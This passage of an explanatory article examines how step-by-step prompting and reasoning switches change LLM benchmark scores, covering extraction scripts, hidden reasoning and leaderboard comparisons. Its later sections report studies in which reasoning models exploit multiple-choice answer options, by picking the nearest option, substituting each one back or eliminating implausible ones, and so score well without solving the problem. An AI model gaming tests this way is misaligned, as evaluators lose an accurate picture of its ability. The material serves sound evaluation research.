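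The version that averaged the directions over all the questions of a task is a better guide to the models' own ability, because an average over 1,319 GSM8K problems can hardly contain the answer to each one. It brought no improvement on most tasks, and its overall averages of 46% and 50% were about the same as those for direct answering. However, it raised Llama from 9% to 32% and Qwen from 20% to 44% on GSM8K, and Llama from 0% to 48% on arithmetic with several operations. On these tasks, making the same change to one hidden state for every question was enough to recover part of the ability that the direct instruction had suppressed.

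Llama's 9% fairly reflects how often it can produce the right number immediately, but it is a very poor measure of whether the model can solve school mathematics problems. The prompt alone creates an elicitation gap of 76 points.

### Twenty-five trials of every question

All the scores so far come from a single answer per question or from an average. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School study, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked every question in GPQA Diamond 25 times under each prompt. The test has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at doctoral level. Besides average accuracy, the researchers counted how many questions a model got right in all 25 trials, in at least 90% of them, and in at least 51%.

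One study tested five models without built-in reasoning, comparing "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly without any explanation or thinking. The step-by-step prompt generally raised average accuracy, by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4 for GPT-4o mini, though the GPT-4o mini gain was not statistically significant. The share of questions answered correctly in all 25 trials rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly changed for GPT-4o and fell for the other three models. The largest fall was 17.2 points, or 34 questions, for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

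Among the three reasoning models, average accuracy rose by only 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also lost 13.1 points on the strictest measure. The instruction to answer directly may not have stopped these models from reasoning. If it didn't, the comparison measures the effect of asking a model to reason when it is already reasoning, not the effect of reasoning itself.

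Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made the ordinary models take 35% to 600% longer to reply (about 5 to 15 seconds) and the reasoning models 20% to 80% longer (about 10 to 20 seconds).

### How the average can rise while perfect records fall

Suppose a test has five easy questions and five hard ones. When a model answers directly, it always gets the easy questions right and has a 10% chance of getting each hard one right. Reasoning raises its chance on each hard question to 50%, but the model sometimes makes a mistake in its reasoning, so its chance on each easy question falls to 96%.

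The chance of 25 correct answers in a row to an easy question is then 0.96²⁵, or about 36%. For a hard question it is practically zero. The expected results are:

| Measure | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 55% | 73% |
| Questions right in at least 13 of 25 trials | 50% | 75% |
| Questions right in at least 23 of 25 trials | 50% | 46% |
| Questions right in all 25 trials | 50% | 18% |

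Reasoning raises the score by 18 points on the first measure and lowers it by 32 on the last, though the model is the same in every row. Meincke and colleagues give the same explanation for their own results: reasoning helps with difficult questions but introduces occasional errors on easy ones.

The last row also depends heavily on the number of trials. When the model reasons, it would have a perfect record on about 42% of the questions with 5 trials instead of 25, and on about 1% with 100 trials. When it answers directly, the figure would stay at 50% either way. Which measure matters depends on the use. Someone checking whether a model can ever solve a problem would look at average accuracy or an even lower threshold, while a company that runs the same request thousands of times would care about the last row.

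### Task mix and guessing

Published gains vary partly because studies include different tasks. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's results, the average effect of reasoning on the three arithmetic tasks was 60 points for Llama and 62 for Qwen. On the four tasks covering causes, common sense and general knowledge, it was 3 points for Llama and 1 for Qwen. With the same models and prompts, a benchmark containing only the arithmetic tasks would therefore show a large benefit from reasoning, while one containing only the other four would show almost none.

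The number of possible answers matters as well. If a model can work out the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a success rate of g, its score is

s = k + (1 − k)g, so that k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

On the task of deciding who is lying, g is 50%, and Llama's scores of 51% and 92% correspond to k = 2% and k = 84%. The published gain is about 40 points, but the share of questions that the model could work out rose by about 82, more than on GSM8K. Guessing is worth almost nothing on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, so the full gain shows up in the score. (Answer options may also change how a model reasons, quite apart from the guesses they allow.)

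### When the script cannot read the answer

A direct-prompting score below the guessing rate suggests that something other than ability affected the result. Kojima and colleagues tested a GPT-3 model on StrategyQA with two ways of asking for the final answer. With wording adapted to the answer format, the model scored 12.7% with direct prompting and 54.8% with step-by-step prompting. With "The answer is", it scored 54.3% and 52.3%. On the same questions, step-by-step prompting therefore raised the score by 42 points with the first wording and lowered it by 2 with the second. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% cannot be a measure of what the model knew.

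*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that without reasoning, Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open model, scored 3% at labelling texts as positive or negative and 2% on mathematics. The researchers tried three versions of the direct prompt, including one with the instruction in the system message, and concluded that the model cannot answer without its steps. The mathematics score may well support that conclusion, but the labelling score does not, because random labels would score around 50%. Most of the labelling replies must have been missing, unreadable or consistently reversed. Rewording the prompt cannot show which, but reading the replies would.

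Such failures can also hide a gain from step-by-step reasoning. In tests by Sprague and colleagues, the script found no answer in 13.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's step-by-step replies on MMLU-Pro, compared with 1.0% of its direct replies. If an evaluator marks these replies as wrong, the measured effect of reasoning could be as much as 12 percentage points too low.

### Did the direct prompt stop the reasoning?

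Recent models often reason without being asked. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, gave models the GSM8K problems with no instruction and compared the results with replies that began "Let's think step by step". Two of their models were the ones Mehrafarin and Konstas used, so the two studies can be compared.

| Prompt | Study | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
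|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer, show no steps | Mehrafarin and Konstas | 9% | 20% |
| No instruction | Pushkin and colleagues | 67.3% | 88.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | Pushkin and colleagues | 81.4% | 90.9% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | Mehrafarin and Konstas | 85% | 90% |

The two studies report similar scores with reasoning, but they differ on how much reasoning improves performance. The gain for Qwen is 70 points in one study and 2 in the other, because Qwen already wrote out its steps without an instruction. The gain for Llama is 76 points in one and 14 in the other. Without an instruction, Llama sometimes gave an answer first and reasoned afterwards. On one problem about mixing drinks, it began with 16 litres, reached the correct 15 in its working, and then returned to 16 by the end of its reasoning.

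Models can now score lower with worked examples that include written steps, the method Wei and colleagues introduced, than with no instruction. Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics, scored 83.8% on the problems alone and at most 74.2% with examples from the GSM8K training set. Pushkin and colleagues report a similar loss for Qwen, from 88.6% to at most 83.4%, but their own results include 87.6% with four such examples, which makes the loss about 1 point. Llama gained up to 13 points from the examples. The marking script affected scores more than the examples did. With one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when the script searched for the training set's answer format, and 86.9% when the model received a second prompt for its final number.

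Meincke and colleagues also tested models without instructions and found that many reasoned briefly. That condition dropped the required answer format as well, so either change could explain a difference from the other prompts.

An evaluator can check whether a model told to answer directly did so by measuring how soon the answer appears in its reply. In the GSM8K tests by Sprague and colleagues, the average position where the answer began ranged across models from 22 to 37 characters in direct replies and from 437 to 1,048 characters in step-by-step replies. This check covers only visible text. A reasoning model may give a one-word reply after thousands of hidden reasoning tokens, so the evaluator has to look at the token count in the logs or turn reasoning off through a separate setting.

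## Reasoning switched on and off across model families

Many newer models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off, so evaluators no longer have to rely on an instruction such as "think step by step". *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared the setting with the instruction on a shared set of questions and logged the tokens each model used. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.74 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.10. To attribute this gap to a difference between model families, one would need to know whether the "off" setting fully disabled reasoning in both models and whether the gap also appears on other tasks.

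### Eight prompts on ten datasets

The ten datasets contain 4,348 multiple-choice questions on medicine, physics, mathematics, industrial sensors and general knowledge up to graduate level. Preet and colleagues tested 27 configurations, each pairing a model with one reasoning setting. They either requested no reasoning or set a budget of 1,024, 8,192 or 24,576 reasoning tokens, on top of 4,096 tokens for the reply. Each configuration answered each question once per prompt.

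The experiment tested eight prompts on eight models from Meta, Mistral and IBM with no reasoning requested, and on four GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models with reasoning on. The first row of the table gives accuracy with a prompt that asks only for the answer letter. The other rows give the change from that accuracy in percentage points.

| Prompt | Eight models, no reasoning requested | Four models, reasoning on |
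|---|---|---|
| Answer letter only | 48.27% | 70.84% |
| Invent and solve three similar problems first | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Make a plan first | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Think step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Think step by step as a reliability engineer | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Reason inductively, step by step | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Write a background document first | −1.09 | −2.95 |
| Repeat the prompt | −1.15 | −0.39 |

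The five prompts that ask for reasoning helped the first group by nearly the same amount, with no statistically significant differences among them. Preet and colleagues conclude that all five work the same way, by getting the model to write out a derivation before it answers. Repeating the prompt, which makes it longer without asking for reasoning, did not help, so length alone cannot explain the gain.

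None of the five had a measurable effect on models that were already reasoning, much as Meincke and colleagues found with theirs. The two columns contain different models, so comparing across columns is less direct than comparing within one.

A gain of 4 to 5 points is much smaller than the 28 points that Sprague and colleagues measured on mathematics, but it matches their 4.2 points on knowledge questions. Most of these datasets test knowledge at least in part. The averages weight every dataset equally, so the 30 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, count as much as the 779 from CURE-Bench, a medical dataset. A single AIME answer changes a model's average by a third of a point.

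### The switch in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4

GPT-5.4 scored 61.20% without reasoning and 73.94% with a reasoning budget of 8,192 tokens, a net gain of 554 correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 68.11% to 70.22%, a net gain of 75. GPT-5.4 answered all 4,348 questions, while Claude answered 3,569 from nine datasets. The difference of 779 equals the size of CURE-Bench.

Both gains are measured against the prompt that asks only for a letter, which is the only prompt Preet and colleagues used with the commercial reasoning models. It is therefore unclear how much of GPT-5.4's 12.74-point gain a step-by-step instruction would have produced with reasoning off.

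The next table shows some of the 18 configurations that answered all 4,348 questions.

| Model | Reasoning budget | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8,192 tokens | 73.94% | 72.68–75.28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,024 tokens | 73.37% | 72.03–74.70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8,192 tokens | 70.65% | 69.27–72.01% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,192 tokens | 63.73% | 62.30–65.18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | none | 63.55% | 62.17–65.00% |
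| Mistral Large | none | 61.50% | 60.05–62.95% |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 61.20% | 59.73–62.63% |

GPT-5.4 trails Llama 4 Maverick by 2.35 points without reasoning, but with reasoning it leads the table and beats Maverick by more than 10 points. The 2.35-point gap is barely larger than its margin of error, which is about 2 points if we treat the two runs as independent. GPT-5.4 without reasoning also trails a far smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning, so a leaderboard that mixes reasoning settings can be very misleading.

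GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 probably change places too, with GPT-5.4 behind when its reasoning is off and ahead when it is on. Preet and colleagues leave Claude out of this table because it has no CURE-Bench score, but the totals allow a rough comparison on the nine datasets the two models share. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 could have matched Claude on those datasets only if it got less than 30% of CURE-Bench right. Maverick's scores with and without CURE-Bench imply that Maverick got about 69%. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 would fall behind Claude on the shared datasets only if it got more than 91% of CURE-Bench right.

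Other averages in the study are not comparable at all. Direct prompting averages 60.79% across all its runs, but 48.27% on the eight models in the first column above. The higher figure includes the strongest commercial models, which the study ran only with direct prompting. The three Claude Sonnet 4.6 configurations covered only two, two and six of the ten datasets, so their high scores do not belong in the ranking either.

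### Why eight times the budget added so little

Raising the reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added 0.48 points for GPT-5, 0.57 for GPT-5.4, 2.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. The models used little of the extra allowance, as average use rose by only 342 to 788 tokens per question. With 8,192 tokens available, average use ranged from 590 tokens for GPT-5.4 to 1,611 for Gemini, or 7% to 20% of the budget.

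A reasoning budget is an upper limit, so raising it can only matter on questions where the model would have reached the old limit. Suppose nine questions in ten need 300 reasoning tokens and the tenth needs 3,200. The average is then 590 tokens, the same as GPT-5.4's, and a limit of 1,024 is too low for only a tenth of the questions. If a higher limit raises accuracy on that tenth from 50% to 56%, the overall score rises by 0.6 percentage points.

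GPT-5.4 gained 0.57 points, or a net of about 25 questions, which may be due to chance. If one answer in ten changed between right and wrong, the margin of error would be about 0.9 points.

Preet and colleagues describe scores that rise sharply when reasoning is turned on and then level off. This fits GPT-5.4, which gained 12.17 of its 12.74 points with the smallest budget. Claude Sonnet 4, however, gained only from the larger budget. With the small budget it used an average of 406 reasoning tokens per question and scored 68.11%, the same as without reasoning. An evaluator who tested only the small budget would have concluded that reasoning does not improve Claude's score on these questions.

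### When "off" does not mean off

A model may reason even when asked not to, so Preet and colleagues checked the logs. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 used no reasoning tokens on any question. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions, using an average of 1,369 tokens on each of those. Averaged over all the questions, that is about 250 tokens per question, more than half of what Claude used with its small reasoning budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting that suppressed reasoning.

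GPT-5's score rose by 16.86 points, from 56.16% to 73.02%, when it received the larger budget. Preet and colleagues rightly exclude this figure from their estimates of the effect of reasoning, because GPT-5 also did some unrequested reasoning in the "off" condition. If that reasoning helped, the score with no reasoning would have been lower and the effect larger.

The token log covers only the separate reasoning channel, but a model can also reason in its visible reply. The BAAI FlagEval Team's *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes models that, with reasoning turned off, wrote extremely long chains listing every possibility they could generate. To verify that reasoning is off, an evaluator therefore has to check that the reasoning-token count is zero for each question and that the visible reply is short. An average count close to zero can hide a minority of questions with long reasoning.

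Visible reasoning might even explain Claude's small gain. Preet and colleagues' script searches the whole reply for the answer, so a model that ignored the instruction to give only a letter and reasoned through the problem first would not be penalized. They also logged the length of the visible replies, so the question can be settled from their records.

The distinction between reasoning on and reasoning off is harder to draw for some newer models. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* describes an effort parameter with four levels that influences how readily the model reasons. Two questions under the same setting can get very different amounts of reasoning, so an evaluator cannot tell from the setting's name how much the model did.

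### The first answer or the last

Preet and colleagues used one extraction procedure for every prompt. The model had to give its answer in a small block of structured text, and a script took the last such block in the reply. If the script found none, it prompted the model again, and after three failed attempts in total it marked the question wrong.

Taking the last answer block matters greatly for the prompt that has the model invent and solve three similar problems first, because that prompt asks for a block after each practice problem and another after the real question. In the group without reasoning, 95.4% of the replies contained more than one block, and in 72.25% the first block differed from the last. If the script had taken the first block, this prompt's accuracy would have been 22.50% instead of 52.96%. That 30.46-point drop would have moved it from the best of the eight prompts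 to by far the worst. For the other prompts, taking the first block instead of the last changed accuracy by 0.10 points on average.

The 22.50% score is close to the 21% or so expected from guessing, given the number of options in each dataset. A score near chance makes sense because the script would have been comparing the answer to an invented problem with the key for the real one.

Answer extraction can also inflate scores when reasoning is turned off. On word puzzles, the FlagEval team avoided a script that accepts any reply containing the right words, because a long list of possible answers will often include them by chance. Models with reasoning turned off were especially prone to writing such lists.

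Some low scores in *FlagEval Findings Report* seem to reflect formatting errors rather than a lack of ability. On a set of programming problems, GPT-5 mini scored 68.4% at low effort, 25.7% at medium and 75.7% at high. Reasoning is unlikely to have caused such a large drop only at medium effort. The team notes that some programs with correct logic failed because they expected input in a different format, and counts these as errors in following instructions. The low score at medium effort may have had the same cause.

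### Health data from wearable devices

*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested step-by-step prompts on questions that require a lot of calculation. A model receives up to 500 days of measurements from a real person's wearable device, such as step counts, sleep and resting heart rate, along with blood tests and demographic details. It then chooses one of ten answers. Some of the 4,084 questions ask for a trend or the strongest relationship between two signals, and others ask what the data imply about the person's health.

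The two prompts were identical except for the closing instruction, which asked either for step-by-step reasoning or for a single letter.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Reasoning effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 72.9% | +1.6 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.3% | 53.2% | +4.9 pp |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.6% | 60.2% | +19.6 pp |
| Gemma 4 26B | 35.7% | 42.5% | +6.8 pp |
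| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 51.2% | +17.7 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0% | 50.6% | +18.6 pp |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2% | 29.2% | +2.0 pp |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.6% | 19.8% | −0.8 pp |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained up to 27 points on questions about one signal and up to 14 on questions that combine several. The eight open-weight models gained an average of 2.3 points on the first type and 3.0 on the second.

Switching reasoning on also changes the ranking of the models. Claude Sonnet 4 leads Opus 4.6 by 7.7 points with direct answers but trails it by 7.0 with a chain of thought. Gemma 4, an open model, is slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 with direct answers but almost 9 points behind when both use a chain of thought.

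Lee and colleagues attribute any difference between the two conditions to reasoning alone, because the rest of the prompt is the same. That holds only if the models did not reason in the direct condition, and the paper reports no reasoning-token counts to confirm this. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 71.3% in the direct condition is suspicious because it is higher than any other model's score with a chain of thought and equals GPT-5.4's score when it could run Python code on the data. Many of the questions require correlations over weeks of measurements, which a model can hardly compute without intermediate steps. Gemini probably reasoned in a hidden channel under both prompts. If so, the 1.6-point difference between its scores measures only the effect of asking it to reason.

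Gemini 2.5 Pro makes this harder to interpret. Preet and colleagues found no setting that stops it from reasoning, yet here it gained 18.6 points. The single-letter instruction may have shortened its hidden reasoning, or some of its direct replies may have been empty, which Lee and colleagues count as wrong. Token counts and the number of empty replies would help distinguish these explanations.

The open-weight models gained little because most of them could not do the calculations even with written steps. Llama 3.2 3B chose the same letter for 51.5% of the questions when it answered directly. With a chain of thought, the share of its most frequent letter fell to 13.5%, close to the 10% expected from an even spread, but its accuracy rose by only 1.7 points.

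### Newer models on the same questions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest like-for-like comparison in *Beyond Correctness*, with 25 models, including several from 2026. Each model answered the same 2,415 questions about images, once with reasoning on and once with it off, while the other settings stayed fixed. One language model judged whether the answers were correct, and another checked whether reasoning had leaked into the visible reply, for example as draft analysis or self-correction.

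| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning effect | "Off" replies with leaked reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 70.4% | 83.5% | +13.1 pp | 8.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 66.5% | 73.2% | +6.7 pp | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.1% | 67.7% | +6.6 pp | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.7% | 69.5% | +8.9 pp | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.5% | 67.6% | +8.2 pp | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 74.9% | +15.7 pp | 0.3% |
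| MiMo v2.5 | 55.0% | 55.5% | +0.4 pp | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 25.2% | 23.1% | −2.1 pp | 32.2% |

Turning reasoning on raises scores by an average of 6.2 points across all 25 models. GPT-5.5 scores slightly below both Claude Opus models and its own predecessor with reasoning off, but leads all three by at least 5 points with reasoning on. The questions don't fairly represent everyday use, because Wang and colleagues chose prompts that produce badly formed replies and paid particular attention to difficult replies with reasoning off. That choice may have widened the gap between scores with reasoning on and off.

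The evidence is more limited for the models of late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* reports that OpenAI's model scored 45 with reasoning off on the testing firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten evaluations. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 53 with reasoning on and used 60 million output tokens instead of 12 million. If both scores come from the same version of the index, reasoning added 8 points. The index includes long tasks in which the model uses tools, so the model can also make progress through its actions and visible text when reasoning is off.

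More reasoning does improve scores on this kind of test. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra at 43 with low effort, 52 with medium and 57 with maximum. Unlike the models that left most of their budget unused on multiple-choice questions, it produced far more tokens at each higher level, going from 10.3 to 18.2 and then 54.3 million. The plateau that Preet and colleagues found is probably due more to their short questions than to a general limit on what reasoning can add.

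### Is the task too easy?

A model that already answers almost everything correctly has little to gain. Percentage points hide this, so it helps to calculate the net share of errors that reasoning removes:

share of errors removed = (score with reasoning − score without) / (100% − score without)

In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B's exact-match score rose from 96.1% to 97.6% with reasoning on. The gain was only 1.5 points, but errors fell by 38%, the same proportion as for GPT-5.5 on the image questions, where its score rose 15.7 points.

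Reasoning may even lower accuracy on tasks that a model already does well. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual characters, found that reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B less accurate at recognising palindromes. On four tasks where Gemma 4 31B's accuracy was already nearly perfect, reasoning made essentially no difference.

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 more than Claude Sonnet 4, and this ceiling does not explain the difference. Without reasoning, Claude scored 32 points below the maximum on Preet and colleagues' questions, yet reasoning removed only 7% of its errors, compared with 33% for GPT-5.4. On the wearable data, where both models got more than half the questions wrong without reasoning, it removed 9% of Claude's errors and 27% of GPT-5.4's. The two studies used different questions and different ways of turning reasoning on, so their agreement suggests a real difference between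 these models on multiple-choice tests.

In the FlagEval team's tests, turning reasoning on raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 16 points on deciphering coded messages, 17 on college coursework and 19 on Connections, a puzzle about sorting sixteen words into four groups, but lowered its score on following precise instructions by 4 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, gained 13 points on instructions and almost nothing on coursework. Each test has only 19 to 57 problems, so the individual figures are rough.

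Some tasks require little reasoning. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 predicted how particular people would answer survey questions. Turning reasoning on changed their accuracy by at most 2 points and made each prediction 3 to 21 times slower.

### Verbosity and training

A model that writes its reasoning into the visible reply should lose less when the evaluator turns the reasoning channel off. GPT-5.5 fits this well, since it leaked almost no reasoning and gained the most from having the channel on in Wang and colleagues' study. Across their 25 models, the correlation between the leak rate and the gain is −0.47. Without the three OpenAI models it shrinks to −0.13, so leakage might help explain why OpenAI's models gain so much, but it explains little of the difference among the others. MiMo v2.5, for example, leaked reasoning less often than Kimi K2.6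 and still gained almost nothing. The leak rate is also an imperfect measure of verbosity because it leaves out concise, polished explanations, which can also help a model reach the answer.

Training can affect both the "on" and "off" scores. Qwen3's switch works much like the one in DeepSeek's template for V4. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the developers trained the largest Qwen3 models on examples with and without reasoning, and the smaller models learned both modes from the largest ones. The "off" score therefore depends on how well the developers trained that mode, as well as on what the model can do without written steps.

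The FlagEval team's results on Connections show how much reasoning can affect scores. The first two rows are for a single Qwen3 model that can switch reasoning on or off, and the last two are for later versions that the developers trained separately for each mode.

| Qwen3-235B version | Connections score |
|---|---|
| Switchable model, reasoning off | 28.2% |
| Switchable model, reasoning on | 55.6% |
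| July 2025 version without reasoning | 70.2% |
| July 2025 version with reasoning | 50.8% |

Reasoning raised the score by 27 points in the first pair and lowered it by 19 in the second. Most of that reversal comes from the version without reasoning, which scored 42 points higher than the switchable model with reasoning off. DeepSeek's scores also rose, from 5.6% for V3 to 45.2% for V3.1 with reasoning off.

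Better training for direct answers may have taught these models to write more steps in the visible reply. If so, longer replies are one way the training improves performance. Preet and colleagues suggest another possibility, that some models already do part of the work internally while producing a direct answer. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing models that differ only in their training, with strict limits on both the visible reply and the reasoning channel.

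## Reasoning before or after seeing the answer options

On a multiple-choice test, a model can reason about the answer options as well as the question. Preet and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, so part of GPT-5.4's gain from reasoning may have come from the options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured how much models gain from the options by changing whether and when the options appeared. They tested 11 reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, and 16 ordinary chat models, such as GPT-4o, on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K.

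### One question in five formats

The pencil problem from the first section (7 boxes of 12, less the 59 handed out) shows the formats, with three invented wrong answers.

| Format | What the model sees | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | The question | Reasons, then writes a number |
| Options first | The question with A. 84, B. 25, C. 143, D. 19 | Reasons, then picks a letter |
| Options last | The question, and the four options only after it has reasoned | Reasons, then picks a letter at once |
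| Options only | A. 84, B. 25, C. 143, D. 19 | Reasons, then picks a letter |
| None of the above | The question with A. 84, B. No other option is correct, C. 143, D. 19 | Reasons, then picks a letter |

On a test with four options per question, "No other option is correct" replaces the right answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest, so a model that always picks it does no better than guessing. Raman and colleagues also used this placeholder in the options-only and options-last formats.

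The options-last format works as intended only if the model picks an answer letter without reasoning again. Most reasoning models cannot do that, so they reason a second time with the options in view. Qwen3 is an exception because the researchers could switch off its reasoning for the second step.

### How much the options add

Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% when they saw the options before reasoning. Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher this way than in free text, and that the gap was even larger for reasoning models. o3 must be an exception, since it scored 77.3% in free text and could gain at most 23 points.

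Guessing accounts for some of the gap. If a test has k options, A_MC is the options-first score and A_FT the free-text score, then exploitation is

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

E is the options-first score minus the score the model would get by answering what it can in free text and guessing the rest. A model that scores 60% in free text should reach 70% on a four-option test, so if it scores 92%, E is 22 points. The expected score for o3 is 83%, so its E cannot exceed 17 points. Such limits help explain why the highest values of E come from small reasoning models rather than the strongest one.

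Strict marking probably widens the gap too. The free-text script compares numerical answers as numbers and checks whether any other answer is algebraically equal to the answer key. A correct answer in slightly different words could fail that check. In the paper's appendix, the prompt labelled as options-first asks for a single letter, and the prompt labelled as free text contains options. The labels are probably wrong, but if the ordinary models received the prompts as labelled, their results do not show the effect of reasoning over the options.

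A test with numerical answers avoids most of the trouble with wording. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 problems in atmospheric science. In one condition the model picked one of four options, and in the other it wrote a program to compute the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without. However, 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems had faulty answer keys. These lowered the computed scores much more than the multiple-choice scores, because a model can still pick the listed option when the key is wrong. The next table covers the 480 problems from sound templates and counts any computed answer within 20% of the key as correct. Its last column uses the multiple-choice score corrected for guessing, as in the section on step-by-step prompts.

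| Model | Options shown | Answer computed | Gap after correcting for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 79.8% | 15.5 pp |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.0% | 60.0% | 26.7 pp |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 69.0% | 12.1 pp |

DeepSeek leads GPT-5.5 by 4 points when the options are visible and trails it by 9 when they are hidden. Exploiting the options does not explain all of the gap, because a model that computes its answer must get every part of a multi-part question right, while one that picks the correct letter gets full credit. Writing code is a smaller concern, since on a separate set of 436 problems the stronger models' scores were within about 3 points of each other whether they wrote a program or worked in prose.

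### Working backwards from the options

The simplest way models used the answer options was to pick the one nearest their own result. Raman and colleagues found replies in which a model computed the same wrong value with the options first as it did in free text, then chose the nearest option, sometimes remarking that its own value was not listed. This often happened, and it explained about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options first and wrong in free text. For Gemma 3 12B, a non-reasoning model, it explained 86%.

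A model can eliminate options without computing anything. An option may have the wrong sign or be far too large, and each one the model rules out improves its odds of guessing correctly among the rest. Elimination is riskier with a "none of the above" placeholder, because the last remaining option may also be wrong. Most reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower when they saw options that included the placeholder after reasoning than when they saw the ordinary options before reasoning. With the question hidden, reasoning models picked the placeholder 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. Their reasoning suggests that they thought it was a trick question.

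A third method is to substitute each option back into the problem. GPT-4o did this on a question from *STEER-ME*, an economics benchmark (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025). In simplified form, John makes wallets and has 3.3 units of capital. With K units, his firm produces 3.97K^0.45 wallets. Adding x units costs x², the expected price tomorrow is 2.7436, and John multiplies future revenue by 0.37. How much capital should he add: 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 or 0.09?

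The profit from adding x is

π(x) = 0.37 × 2.7436 × 3.97 × (3.3 + x)^0.45 − x² ≈ 4.03(3.3 + x)^0.45 − x²

Without the options, the model has to find the peak of this curve. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x ≈ 0.907 / (3.3 + x)^0.55

There is x on both sides, so the model has to approximate. Starting from a guess of 0.4, the right-hand side gives 0.442, and putting that back in gives 0.439, which rounds to the answer. With the options in view, none of this is necessary. Four substitutions are enough:

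| Capital added | Profit |
|---|---|
| 0.44 | 7.10 |
| 0.14 | 7.01 |
| 1.1 | 6.64 |
| 0.09 | 6.97 |

On profit-maximisation questions, a model that sees the answer options can calculate the profit for each and pick the option with the largest, without knowing that the problem calls for a derivative. *STEER-ME* spot-checked correct replies to these questions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all of them used this method. When GPT-4o had to reason before seeing the options, its score fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, about 2 points above guessing. No model tested scored above 10% when answering in free text.

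Sprague and colleagues found that most of the benefit of reasoning on MMLU-Pro came from questions with an equals sign. Substitution could have contributed to those gains, since it requires something to calculate.

### Reasoning first, options last

Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores remain a good proxy for free-text performance if the model reasons only before the options appear. Its reasoning then cannot refer to the options, and because it must respond with a single letter once it sees them, it has no room to try out each of the four. It can only match the answer it already has to the list, or guess.

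The evidence consists of gaps between scores, not correlations with free text. For the ordinary models and Qwen3, the researchers calculated

E_QMC = (options-first score − options-only score) − (options-last score − 1/k)

Subtracting the options-only score removes what a model can get without reading the question, so a positive result means the model gained from considering the question and options together. The result was positive for all but one model, and the Qwen3 models had larger values than any ordinary model.

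The options-last score in this formula counts an answer as right if either the letter or the earlier free-text answer was right. This matters because some models were bad at matching their free-text answer to an option. After a correct free-text answer, Llama 3 8B picked a wrong letter less than 1% of the time, but Qwen2.5 32B did so 67.5% of the time. For a model like Qwen2.5 32B, a score based only on the letter would be far too low, and an evaluator would miss the problem without also marking the free-text answers.

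Matching can also reintroduce the nearest-value method. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a model first answers with the options hidden. A second prompt then gives the instruction to choose the option that best fits that answer, or the closest one if the answer is imperfect. A slightly wrong answer can therefore earn full marks even though the model never reasoned about the options.

### A higher score can overstate the ability

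Suppose a model answers a four-option test directly. It can work out 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, so it scores about 55%. With reasoning, it can work out 50% and rules out two options before guessing on the other half, so it scores about 75%. Reasoning raises the score by 20 points, but it raises the share of answers the model can work out by only 10 points.

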